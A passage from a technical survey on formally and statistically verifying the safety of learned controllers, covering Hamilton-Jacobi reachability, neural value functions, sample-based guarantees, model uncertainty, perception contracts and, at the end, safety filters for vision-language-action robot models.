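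The sets must be tight enough to avoid the unsafe states but coarse enough to repeat. In a cruise-control task, both cars keep moving down the road, so sets that record their positions never repeat. Boxes were also too coarse to rule out a crash. Bacci and colleagues solved both problems with polyhedra that bound the gap between the cars and their relative speed, but not their absolute positions.

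With a limit of 300 seconds per policy, verification proved 20 of 22 cruise-control policies safe, but only 5 of 22 when the measured gap and speed could be off by 0.05. It also succeeded for all 11 bouncing-ball policies and for 3 of 6 cart-pole policies with steps of 0.02 s, though the cart-pole safety rule limited only the pole's angle, not how far the cart moved. All these policies choose between two actions in discrete time, and the harder tasks needed polyhedra designed by hand.

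Teuber and colleagues' method also gives proofs that hold for unlimited time and allows continuous actions, but someone must first find a control-invariant set and prove that it is invariant.

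## What happens to the checks in many dimensions?

The largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe is usually hard to find, so most of the checks so far use a smaller one. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest set directly, for general nonlinear systems and worst-case disturbances, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This is known as the *curse of dimensionality*. The largest tasks in ARCH-COMP have 12 state variables, while a walking robot can have several dozen.

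### The value of a state

Let h(s) measure how safe the state s is at this moment, with h(s) ≥ 0 for safe states. For the car facing the wall, h is the distance d. The *value function* V(s) is the lowest value h will reach, starting from s, if the agent acts as well as possible. The agent can stay safe forever exactly when V(s) ≥ 0. The car's best action is to brake fully, so V = d − v²/10, which is the margin from the earlier sections.

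The value function satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives in this form:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f gives the next state. The lowest margin from now on, V, is the smaller of the present margin, h, and the lowest margin that follows the best action. At 9.3 m and 9 m/s, h is 9.3. Full braking for 0.1 s takes the car to 8.425 m and 8.5 m/s, where V is 8.425 − 7.225 = 1.2. Every other action leads to a lower V, so V at the present state is the smaller of 9.3 and 1.2, which is 1.2.

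For each action, the filter computes the next state and checks the sign of V there. After an acceleration of 1.6 m/s², V is 0.0014, so the action is permissible. After 2 m/s², V is −0.074, so the car is 7.4 cm short of the room it needs. If an action fails, the filter can use the action with the highest value instead.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) points out that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set of safe states. An action that leads out of this set makes harm unavoidable, so every sound filter has to reject it. No sound filter can therefore reject fewer actions than one that rejects only those leading out of the set.

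With disturbances, the equation uses the action whose worst outcome is best. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game in which the disturbance moves second and can respond to the agent's action. Wind doesn't respond to the agent, but the guarantee still has to cover the worst gust within the bounds for the chosen action.

As the time step shrinks to zero, the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name. Without disturbances, and with f now giving the rate of change of the state, it is

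min{ h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of ∇V·f(s, a) } = 0

This version covers only times up to a horizon T, where V(s, T) = h(s). At every state, one of the two terms is zero. Either the present is the worst moment, or V stays constant along the best trajectory, as it does when the car brakes fully.

### What a grid costs

For most systems V has no formula. The classical method stores its value at every point of a grid over the state space, starts with V = h, and works backwards in time. With 100 points per state variable and 8 bytes per value, the cost grows as follows:

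| State variables | Values to store | Memory | One pass at a billion updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.8 GB | 0.1 s |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion TB | 32 million years |

A faster computer barely changes this, because each additional variable multiplies the number of values to compute by 100. A coarser grid helps more but is less accurate. With ten points per variable, 12 variables need only 10¹² values, but speeds from 0 to 45 m/s are 5 m/s apart. Linear interpolation between those points overestimates the car's stopping distance by up to 0.63 m. That error is safe for the car, but interpolation errors in other systems may not be.

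### States and actions

The number of action components matters much less to this method. If the dynamics are affine in the action, ∇V·f is a sum in which each component has its own term. The best choice for a component is its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative. A seven-joint arm therefore needs seven sign checks, while a search over 100 values per joint would try 10¹⁴ combinations. This shortcut works only if each component has its own limits. If components share a limit, as braking and cornering share the tyres' grip, finding the best action requires solving a small optimisation problem.

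Containment tests on sets of actions and box approximations of a permissible set get harder mainly as the number of action components grows. Methods that divide the state space, such as splitting reachable sets or verifying a neural barrier function piece by piece, get harder mainly as the number of state variables grows. The difficulty of verifying a policy network depends on how many inputs and neurons it has, and quantifier elimination slows down with every added state or action variable.

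### Splitting a system into smaller ones

Some large systems consist of small ones that hardly affect each other. Suppose a drone has a position and a velocity along each of three axes, and each axis has its own command. At 100 grid points per variable, three two-variable grids need 30,000 values in total, instead of 10¹² for one six-variable grid. If the rule is to stay inside a rectangular room, the drone is safe exactly when it is safe along every axis, so V is the smallest of the values for the three axes.

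Avoiding an obstacle is more complicated, because the drone needs to be clear of it along only one axis at a time and can switch axes. Suppose the drone will reach a wall in 2 s and can't stop in time, but can climb above it in 1 s. The drone is safe, but checking each axis separately can't establish this, because it can't stay clear horizontally and isn't yet clear vertically. Requiring one axis to be safe throughout is sound but conservative. Bansal and colleagues describe a technique that gives exact results for certain systems, even when their parts share some states or commands, and report results for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables.

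If a system doesn't split exactly, the designer can treat a state variable as a disturbance. For example, suppose the car's braking limit varied between 4 and 5 m/s² with the temperature of its brakes. Tracking the temperature would add a third dimension to the grid. Treating it as unknown avoids that, but the designer must then assume a limit of 4 m/s² throughout and allow 10.1 m for stopping from 9 m/s, even when the car could stop in 8.1 m.

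Using relative coordinates can also reduce the dimension without any loss. Two aircraft flying at the same height have six state variables, a position in the plane and a heading for each. Checking for collisions requires only three, which describe one aircraft's position and heading relative to the other. With 81 points per variable, the grid shrinks from 282 billion values to 531,441. Checking each pair separately isn't enough for three vehicles, because avoiding one may mean hitting another. Bansal and colleagues describe a mixed-integer program that coordinates the pairwise results and proves that three vehicles avoid collisions.

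### Replacing the grid with a network

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, stores V in a neural network instead of a grid. It trains the network at random states and times to reduce the *residual*, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the differential equation. Training starts near the horizon, where V is known, and gradually moves back in time. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has under a million parameters, while a grid for 13 variables would need 10²⁶ values.

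The network needs accurate gradients of V, which are hard to learn in many dimensions. Training on the Bellman equation avoids the need for these gradients, but the equation for V(s) has more than one solution. For the car, a value of −100 in every state also satisfies it. Earlier methods added a discount factor, which leaves a single solution but slightly changes the problem.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, divide the time up to the horizon into slices and work backwards through them. In each slice, they solve

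V(s, t) = min{ h(s), (1 − c) V(s, t + Δt) + c · max over a of V(s + f(s, a)Δr, t) }

where Δt is the time between slices, Δr is the length of a short trial movement, and c = Δt/(Δt + Δr). The later slice is already known. Errors in the current one therefore shrink by at least the factor c with each update, and halve if the two steps are equal. They prove that the exact solution approaches the true value function as both steps shrink to zero. To make the network more cautious, they train it on the lower of two estimates, one from this equation and one from a simulated run.

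The *false-safe rate* is the share of states labelled safe from which the network's own controller fails in simulation. The table shows each method at the learning rate that gave its most accurate safe set. MPC-DeepReach is a version of DeepReach that also learns from a planner's results.

| Method | Vertical drone | Quadrotor (13 variables) | Publisher-subscriber (40 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
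| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% |

The 40-variable system is artificial, with one "publisher" that follows its own course and 39 "subscribers" that can be controlled. Its structure makes the correct answer computable, so it is a good test of accuracy, but it is also simpler than a 40-variable robot would be.

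Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, also train their network on the Bellman equation. To find the best action, they set one component at a time to its upper and lower limits and compare the network's values for the two next states. This takes two evaluations per component, so an action with 39 components needs 78. They tested the network on publisher-subscriber systems where the task was to reach a target. Of the states that could not reach the target, the network wrongly labelled 2.32% as able to in the system with 40 variables, and 2.10% in the system with 80.

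For a quadrotor with 13 variables flying through a gate, the corresponding rate was 0.14%. This is not directly comparable with Contract2Reach's 0.24% on its own quadrotor task, because the two rates have different denominators. Feng and colleagues divide by the number of failing states, which make up about 95% of the states in their task. As a share of the small region labelled safe, the same errors come to between 3% and 4%.

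For a racing car, they also trained a network whose input includes a 128 × 128 pixel overhead image of the track. The car's state, in the usual sense, is still a few quantities that describe its motion, and it has only two commands, but the network has to work out the shape of the track from the pixels. In 50 simulated trials of 40 s, the car never crashed, while the same controller without the filter crashed in about half. A small physical car then drove ten laps of an unfamiliar track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. Without the filter, it had three collisions in the first lap.

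Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, estimate V at a given state by averaging over random points around it, without a grid or a network. They applied this method to a rocket pursuit game with 45 state variables. Their equation is exact only for a special class of problems, and in smaller games the estimates differed from grid solutions by 3% to 20%.

### Small errors at the boundary

A filter with a learned value function is sound only if the network never labels an unsafe state safe. Suppose a network overestimates the car's V by 1 cm. At 9.3 m and 9 m/s, the filter then accepts accelerations up to 1.66 m/s² instead of 1.608 m/s². If the car accelerates at 1.66 m/s², it will hit the wall at 0.3 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

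Such errors affect few states, but they lie near the boundary, which is the only place a filter of this kind acts. A policy that favours speed will therefore keep returning to them. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) simulated an aircraft escaping a pursuer, in a system with six state variables. The network mislabelled only 0.06% of the unsafe states. But in runs that started from states known to be safe, 2.1% ended in a collision when the pursuer was simple, and 7.8% when it was more capable. Mislabelled states may not explain all of these collisions, because the network's gradient also determines the evasive action.

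A low overall error rate can also hide a badly shaped boundary. Lee and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices of the 40-variable system. MPC-DeepReach, which had the lowest false-safe rate, produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of the slices. Contract2Reach did so on 27%, although its false-safe rate was 12 times as high.

One remedy is to train on more states near the boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, compute trajectories that only just stay safe and add them to the training data. For the car, this means braking fully and stopping exactly at the wall. Following that trajectory backwards from the wall traces the whole boundary, d = v²/10. They used the method for a racing car with eight state variables, and the resulting filter takes about 3 ms per step.

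Another is to make the network err on the safe side. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only one sign is dangerous. With τ as the time left until the horizon, the residual is

r = ∂V/∂τ − max over a, min over w of ∇V·f(s, a, w)

where w is the disturbance. A positive r lets the learned value rise above the true one, while a negative r only makes the filter more cautious. ConDR trains the network to keep r slightly below zero. With three state variables, the learned value was at or below the true one in 96% of states, compared with 66% for DeepReach.

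If r is at most δ everywhere, the possible overestimate starts at zero when τ = 0 and grows by at most δ per second, so it never exceeds δT. A filter that requires the learned value to be above δT is then sound, provided the learned value also never exceeds h, which ConDR guarantees by the way it builds the network. Establishing this bound on r everywhere is difficult. For a quadrotor with 13 variables, r was still positive in 3% of sampled states, and no finite sample can show how large r gets between the sampled states.

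In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) close this gap with mixed-integer programming. They fix a backup policy and prove that every state the network labels safe obeys the safety rule, and that the backup policy leads from it to another state labelled safe. The usual one-step check can then use the labelled set, with the backup policy as the substitute. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training continues. To reduce the number of attempts, the method first maps whole regions where these properties fail and trains on samples from them.

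This gives a hard guarantee if the verified model of the system under the backup policy is exact. However, the value networks in the main experiments have only two layers of 32 neurons, and the largest system is a robot arm with six state variables and three action components. The verified set contained 70% of the states from which the backup policy keeps the arm safe. For a cart-pole, the figure was 45%.

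### What random samples can guarantee

For larger systems, sampling can restore a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a network labels a set of states safe. A tester draws N of them independently and at random, simulates the system from each, and sees no failures. If more than a fraction ε of the set were unsafe, each run would succeed with a probability below 1 − ε, and all N would succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this below a small number β, the tester needs

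N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives N = 13,809 samples. If none of them fails, the tester can be 99.9999% confident that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so 13,809 samples are enough for 4 variables or 40. But N grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a limit of one in a million would need 13.8 million samples. If Feng and colleagues' 50 trials without a crash were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below 5.8%.

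The formula assumes that the set was fixed before the sampling began. In practice the first batch often contains failures, and the designer shrinks the set to exclude them. The new set then fits those particular samples, so they are no longer a fair test of it. *Scenario optimisation* allows for this by requiring more samples. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, give the condition

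N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

for convex problems, where d is the number of quantities the optimiser adjusts. If it adjusts only the threshold that V has to exceed, d is 1 and the same ε and β require 29,632 samples. With ten adjustable quantities, they require 47,632.

Smith and colleagues use this for a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. Before the race, they compute a cautious set of states from which a learned policy should overtake safely. When the drone is outside this set, they draw a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulate the policy from random states in the ball. If any run fails, they shrink the ball and try again with new samples, until a whole batch runs without failures and they count the ball as verified. However, each new attempt is another chance for a batch to pass by luck, and they leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

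*Conformal prediction* allows for some failures instead of excluding them all. It sorts the errors, or residuals, in a sample and uses one of the largest as a bound for new cases. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 residuals. The 99th percentile is at rank 198,000, but they used the value at rank 198,137 to allow for chance variation in the sample. This gives 99.9% confidence that the bound holds for at least 99% of the distribution.

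Lin and Bansal applied both methods to learned value functions in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). Feng and colleagues used their approach on the 13-variable quadrotor, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. It verified a set covering 3.65% of the state space, nearly all of the 3.73% that the network had labelled safe. The two other methods they tested verified no part of the learned set.

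These bounds hold only for the distribution that produced the samples. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) assumes that the sampled trajectories are representative of those in deployment. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the dimension, but the consequences of sampling from the wrong distribution can get worse as the dimension grows. Suppose the samples are spread evenly over the range of 12 state variables, but in operation each variable stays within one half of its range. The system then uses only 1/4,096 of the sampled volume, or 0.024%, so a bound of 0.1% would allow every state in that part to be unsafe.

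Even with the right distribution, a 0.1% chance of failure per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent runs.

For each method, the table gives the largest number of state variables demonstrated in the work named, and the guarantee the method provides.

| Method | State variables | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, as used for comparison by Givens and colleagues | 3 | hard, apart from grid error |
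| Formally verified network (Clement and colleagues) | 6 | hard, if the model is exact |
| Exact decomposition (Bansal and colleagues) | 10 | hard, apart from grid error, if the system splits |
| Simulated fallback policy (PS2-RL) | 10 | hard, if the dynamics are known exactly |
| Closed-loop verification (ARCH-COMP) | 12 | hard, for given starting states and a fixed horizon |
| Scenario optimisation (Smith and colleagues) | 12 | probabilistic |
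| Gradient-free network with sampled verification (Feng and colleagues) | 13 | probabilistic |
| ConDR (Givens and colleagues) | 13 | probabilistic bound on the residual, not on collisions |
| Contract2Reach (Lee and colleagues) | 40 | none for the trained network, only measured error rates |
| HJ-Gauss (Molu and colleagues) | 45 | approximate values, with error bounds under further conditions |
| Gradient-free network alone (Feng and colleagues) | 80 | none, only measured error rates |

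## What can be guaranteed when the model or the sensors are uncertain?

Most hard guarantees so far assume an exact model, and many assume exact measurements. Small errors in either can considerably change which accelerations are permissible. For the car 9.3 m from the wall at 9 m/s, the highest permissible acceleration is about 1.61 m/s² if the brakes can later deliver 5 m/s². If they may deliver only 4.5 m/s², the limit falls to about −2.97 m/s², so the car must already brake fairly hard. If the brakes work as expected but the true distance is 0.1 m less than measured, the limit is 1.07 m/s². With both errors, it is −3.48 m/s².

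The brakes matter more than the sensor error here because the weaker brakes add 0.9 m to the stopping distance from 9 m/s, nine times the distance the sensor error takes away.

### Checking the worst case

The one-step check described earlier can allow for both kinds of error, which makes it a *robust* check. If S is the set of states that fit the measurement and W is the bounded set of disturbances, it accepts an action a only if

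f(s, a, w) ∈ C for every s in S and every w in W

The function f gives the next state, and C is a control-invariant set computed for the same disturbances. For the car, the worst case is easy to find because a shorter distance and weaker brakes always make things worse.

This gives a hard guarantee as long as every disturbance and measurement error stays within its bounds, but it makes the agent more cautious than necessary when conditions are better than the worst case. If the check assumes that a car's brakes may deliver only 4.5 m/s², a car cruising at 9 m/s has to start slowing down 9.9 m from the wall, even when its brakes deliver the full 5 m/s² and 9.0 m would be enough.

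Uncertainty about the state can also leave an agent with no action that is permissible in every possible state, even when each state has a permissible action. Suppose an obstacle blocks one half of a corridor and a robot's sensors don't show which half. Steering into the open half is permissible, but neither left nor right is open in both cases, so the robot has to stop while it still has room.

### Fitting the disturbances to recorded behaviour

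Physical limits sometimes provide the set W, but more often engineers have to estimate it from data. They look for a *reachset-conformant* model, meaning one whose reachable set at every time step contains every output the real system could produce from the same initial state and inputs. Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the system.

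The procedure in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) has three steps:

1. Build an ordinary model that predicts a single trajectory.
2. Add uncertain terms in places where the model could be wrong, such as the friction or the sensor readings.
3. Find ranges for these terms that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recorded measurement. This is a linear program.

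Suppose a nominal deceleration of 5 m/s² is chosen before testing, and five test stops then produce 4.9, 5.1, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.1 m/s². The narrowest range centered on the nominal value that contains all five results is 5 ± 0.2 m/s², so the check uses the lower end, 4.8 m/s². A sixth stop could still be 4.7 m/s². If all orderings of the six results are equally likely, each stop is equally likely to deviate most from 5 m/s², so the chance that the sixth falls outside the range is at most one in six.

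With p adjustable ranges and n test runs, the model covers a new run with a probability that is, on average over possible sets of test data, at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

More tests bring this closer to 1, but no finite number of tests reaches 1. Recorded data can therefore disprove conformance, but they can't prove it for all behaviour.

Lützow and colleagues applied the method to a real car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h under different conditions, including a wet disc, a corroded one and several temperatures. A model that they fitted to six of the stops also covered the other two. But the fit adjusted six ranges, so the formula guarantees an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Guaranteeing 95% would take 119 stops. They say that eight are enough only to demonstrate the method. All eight used the same commanded pressure, so even many more such stops would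 not support a guarantee for other braking patterns.

They then doubled a gain in the software that controls the brake pressure. In the next test the pressure rose faster than before, and between 0.2 and 0.4 s the measurements left the predicted sets. Refitting with the new test widened one range from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. Until engineers have enough data from the changed system, they can enlarge the ranges by judgement, but without a statistical guarantee.

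A large system can be fitted one part at a time. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts run in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. They connected a neural network model of the brake's hydraulics to a separate friction model this way. The combined model was more conservative than one fitted to the whole brake, because it could not include the engineers' knowledge of the hydraulics and because each part had its own safety margin.

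The type of check determines how closely a model has to match the recordings. A model can cover each measurement separately and still be unable to reproduce the whole run. For example, it might allow a pendulum to be on the left or the right at each of two moments, but not to change sides between them. Such a model is enough to prove that the pendulum never touches a wall, but not to prove rules about the order of events. A check that restarts from each measured state requires the model to cover every step from one state to the next. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fit models for all three purposes. For a simulated quadrotor, covering every step made the predicted sets about 1.7 times as wide as covering each moment separately.

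They also applied the method to 200 half-second recordings of a KUKA industrial robot. For models that reproduce whole runs, the formula guaranteed average coverage of 97%, and the fitted models covered about 98% of new recordings. A stronger bound applies to the particular model an engineer obtains, rather than to the average. For their pendulum, 500 runs guarantee 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%, and 98% coverage takes about 1,160 runs.

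If the model's predicted sets contain a whole run with a probability of 98%, and a robust proof shows that every run inside those sets is safe, then a run of the real system is safe with a probability of at least 98%. The probability may be higher because a run that leaves the sets doesn't necessarily end in an accident, although the proof no longer covers it.

### Learning the dynamics

Conformance testing keeps the original model and adds uncertainty to it, whereas a *Gaussian process* learns the dynamics from data. For each input x, usually a state and an action, it gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A function called the *kernel* determines how much a measurement at one input reveals about the dynamics at another.

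Suppose a Gaussian process predicts some property of a car from its speed, using a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 2 m/s. Before any measurement, the standard deviation σ is 1 at every speed. After one noise-free measurement at 10 m/s, σ drops to 0 at 10 m/s and 0.80 at 12 m/s, but it is still 1.00 at 16 m/s, which is too far from the measurement for σ to change noticeably.

To use σ in a proof, we need to know how many standard deviations the true function f can be from the prediction. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, build on a theorem that gives the following bound, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

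|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x in the region, where β = B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R limits the measurement noise, and Γ limits how much information the measurements can contain about f. B limits the *norm* of f, which measures how large and rough f is according to the kernel. With B = 2, R = 0.1, Γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, β is about 2.72. The bound holds for all inputs at once, so a filter can use it at every control step without raising the chance of error above 1%.

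The assumption about the norm is the hardest to justify. With the bell-shaped kernel, a finite norm requires f to be very smooth, which rules out sudden changes such as a foot striking the ground or a wheel rolling from asphalt onto ice. B also can't be determined from data alone, because a function can match every measurement and still vary sharply between them. If the norm in the example were 5, β would have to be 5.72, and a filter that used 2.72 would have no guarantee. Skovbekk and colleagues observe that many methods choose these constants ad hoc, which strictly speaking invalidates their guarantees.

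*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses such a model in a run-time filter. Like the earlier checks that predict to a safe ending, the filter simulates a simple backup policy after each proposed action, but it also surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with very high probability. Every ellipsoid must lie in the safe set, and the last one must lie in the backup policy's invariant set.

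With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the bound for 1,000 steps is a 90% probability of staying safe throughout.

The method doesn't need a full model of the dynamics in advance, but it needs a backup policy and an invariant set that are valid for the real system. It also assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the predicted states are roughly normally distributed. In one of the obstacle tasks, the predicted states failed a normality test at 13 of 21 prediction steps. Each test used 5,000 samples, so it could detect small deviations from normality. In most of the other tasks, the predictions passed more often.

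The experiments covered ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The results are safety probabilities at the end of training, not counts of violations. The table compares the filter with two methods that train with a safety constraint but don't filter actions:

| Task | Theoretical lower bound | With the filter | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | 98% | 100% | 100% | 91.0% |
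| Cart-pole, reach a speed | 98% | 100% | 98.0% | 81.1% |
| Mountain car | 90% | 100% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| Obstacle 1 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacle 2 | 98% | 100% | 93.9% | 0% |
| Obstacle 3 | 98% | 100% | 90.0% | 14.8% |
| Obstacle 4 | 98% | 100% | 92.4% | 0% |
| Road, one dimension | 99% | 100% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Road, two dimensions | 99% | 100% | 96.9% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | 90% | 100% | 97.6% | 0% |

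The comparison favours the filter because the other two methods had no backup policy. The perfect scores also leave out the beginning of training, when the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated and some violations occurred. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the filter overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup policy kept the robot upright and earned the full reward for that.

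Computation time is another obstacle. In a cart-pole timing test, choosing an action took 0.75 s when the filter looked 5 steps ahead and 6.5 s when it looked 100 steps ahead.

For systems with finitely many states and actions, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the unsafe early phase by first collecting data from a simulator or earlier runs. It uses this data to compute a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with a chosen confidence, and it filters actions based on the worst case in that set.

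### Sensing through a neural network

A neural network usually estimates a car's distance and lane position from camera images, and nobody can specify in advance how accurate it will be in every scene. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois addresses this with *perception contracts*, which specify how far the estimates may be from the true state. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

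The earlier lane-keeping car, which halves its offset x at every step, shows how a contract can follow from a safety rule. If the network's estimate is wrong by e metres, the next offset is 0.5x − 0.5e. The car therefore stays within 1 m of the centre as long as the error is at most 2 − |x| metres, which is 2 m in the middle of the lane and 1 m at the edge of the allowed range.

This part of the argument is a hard guarantee if the network respects the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that researchers can only test a contract on data, because perception depends on the environment in such complex ways. If they test it on random images, the sample-based bounds from the previous section apply, and the result is probabilistic.

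After early work on lane keeping, *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) analysed two flight systems, with 6 and 12 state variables. The method adjusts the contract using the data and the safety requirement. It identifies conditions under which an aircraft can touch down safely on a runway and a drone can fly through a series of gates. It can also find conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

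A filter can use an error bound while the system is running. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* infers the set of states that fit the current observation and chooses the action for the riskiest of them. If the car measures 9.3 m with an error of up to 0.1 m, the riskiest distance is 9.2 m. Measurement-robust barrier functions add a similar margin to the barrier condition. With α = 10, this margin lowers the car's limit under that condition from 1.67 to 1.11 m/s². But a barrier function of this kind may not exist if the error bound is too large (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*).

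Their own method verifies a fixed controller before deployment. It assumes that the estimation error takes the most harmful value within its bounds at every moment, and computes the lowest safety margin that can result. Ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes that the controller knows the true state. Fixing the controller avoids this assumption, because the errors and disturbances are then the only variables left to optimize.

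In one test, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A neural network estimated its position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and set bounds that contained a chosen share of them. Starting from the centreline, the aircraft was provably safe for bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% the original controller failed, but the method identified other settings of the controller's two gains that remained safe.

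With 99.68% of images within the error bounds, about one in 310 still falls outside them. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, a 20 s run would have a 47% chance of including at least one such image. The proof wouldn't cover a run that included one, although a single large error would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, since the proof allows for the worst error within the bounds at every moment.

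The second test used a rover driving in the dark, which loses track of its position by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long it could safely leave the headlights off. They also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, but the simulations missed many of the states from which a collision was possible, because random errors tend to cancel out and the worst case may require them all to point the same way. In a separate comparison, the region that NNV, a tool that propagates sets, marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs.

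### Conditions absent from the data

Suppose engineers test a car's brakes only on dry roads and always measure a deceleration of at least 4.8 m/s². A check based on these tests would allow about 8.4 m for the car to stop from 9 m/s. On ice, the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s², and the car would need 40.5 m. More tests on dry roads would raise the calculated coverage without making the car safer on ice, because the formula applies only to new runs under the same mix of conditions as the tests.

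A Gaussian process can detect unfamiliar conditions only if they affect its inputs. If road temperature is an input and all the data come from warm days, σ grows as the road gets colder, and the filter becomes more conservative. If the only inputs are speed and acceleration, the model gives the same prediction and the same σ on an icy road as on a dry one, so σ stays small even though the prediction is wrong.

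Perception contracts have the same limitation. If the tests include the height of the sun, a designer can forbid landings when the sun is too low, but the tests can't rule out problems caused by conditions that nobody thought to vary. Bounds fitted to ordinary errors also don't cover errors caused by someone deliberately manipulating the sensors.

A robust check can cover conditions that never appeared in any test if its bounds come from physical limits that include those conditions. Assuming a braking deceleration of only 1 m/s² would keep the car safe on ice, but the car would also have to drive on dry roads as if they were icy.

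An alternative is to compare each new measurement with the predicted set and switch to a more cautious model as soon as a measurement falls outside it. This works only if the mismatch appears early enough to keep the system safe. A car that cruises onto ice may show no sign of reduced grip until it brakes, and by then it may not have enough room to stop.

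## Can the checks be applied to robots and software agents driven by large models?

Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into motor commands. Most of the work below uses π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In the simulated tests, it outputs actions in *chunks* of ten, each covering half a second at 20 actions per second. Each action has seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

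The verification tools described earlier can't prove in advance that a VLA chooses only permissible actions. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. A verifier also needs a formula for the inputs it has to cover, and no formula describes every image in which a glass stands near the robot's arm. π0.5 also builds its actions from random noise, so a proof would have to cover every noise value. A safety filter avoids these problems because it only compares the proposed action with the positions of the robot and the obstacles.

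Training can teach a VLA to avoid obstacles but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight VLAs on collision-free demonstrations and tested them in simulation, where π0.5 did best overall. In the hardest test with a human hand in the way, it completed 51.3% of runs without breaking a rule and collided in 10.0%. When trained on a tenth of the demonstrations, it had collided in 12.7%, so ten times the data reduced collisions by only about a fifth. A conventional motion planner with privileged information from the simulator succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided.

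The main LIBERO-Safety experiments don't include run-time filters. Most research on these filters uses SafeLIBERO, an older benchmark released with the AEGIS filter.

### How AEGIS works

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present AEGIS as the first method to apply barrier functions to a VLA. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
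2. An object detector finds this object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the middle, as likely errors, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. An optimiser fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains these points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.
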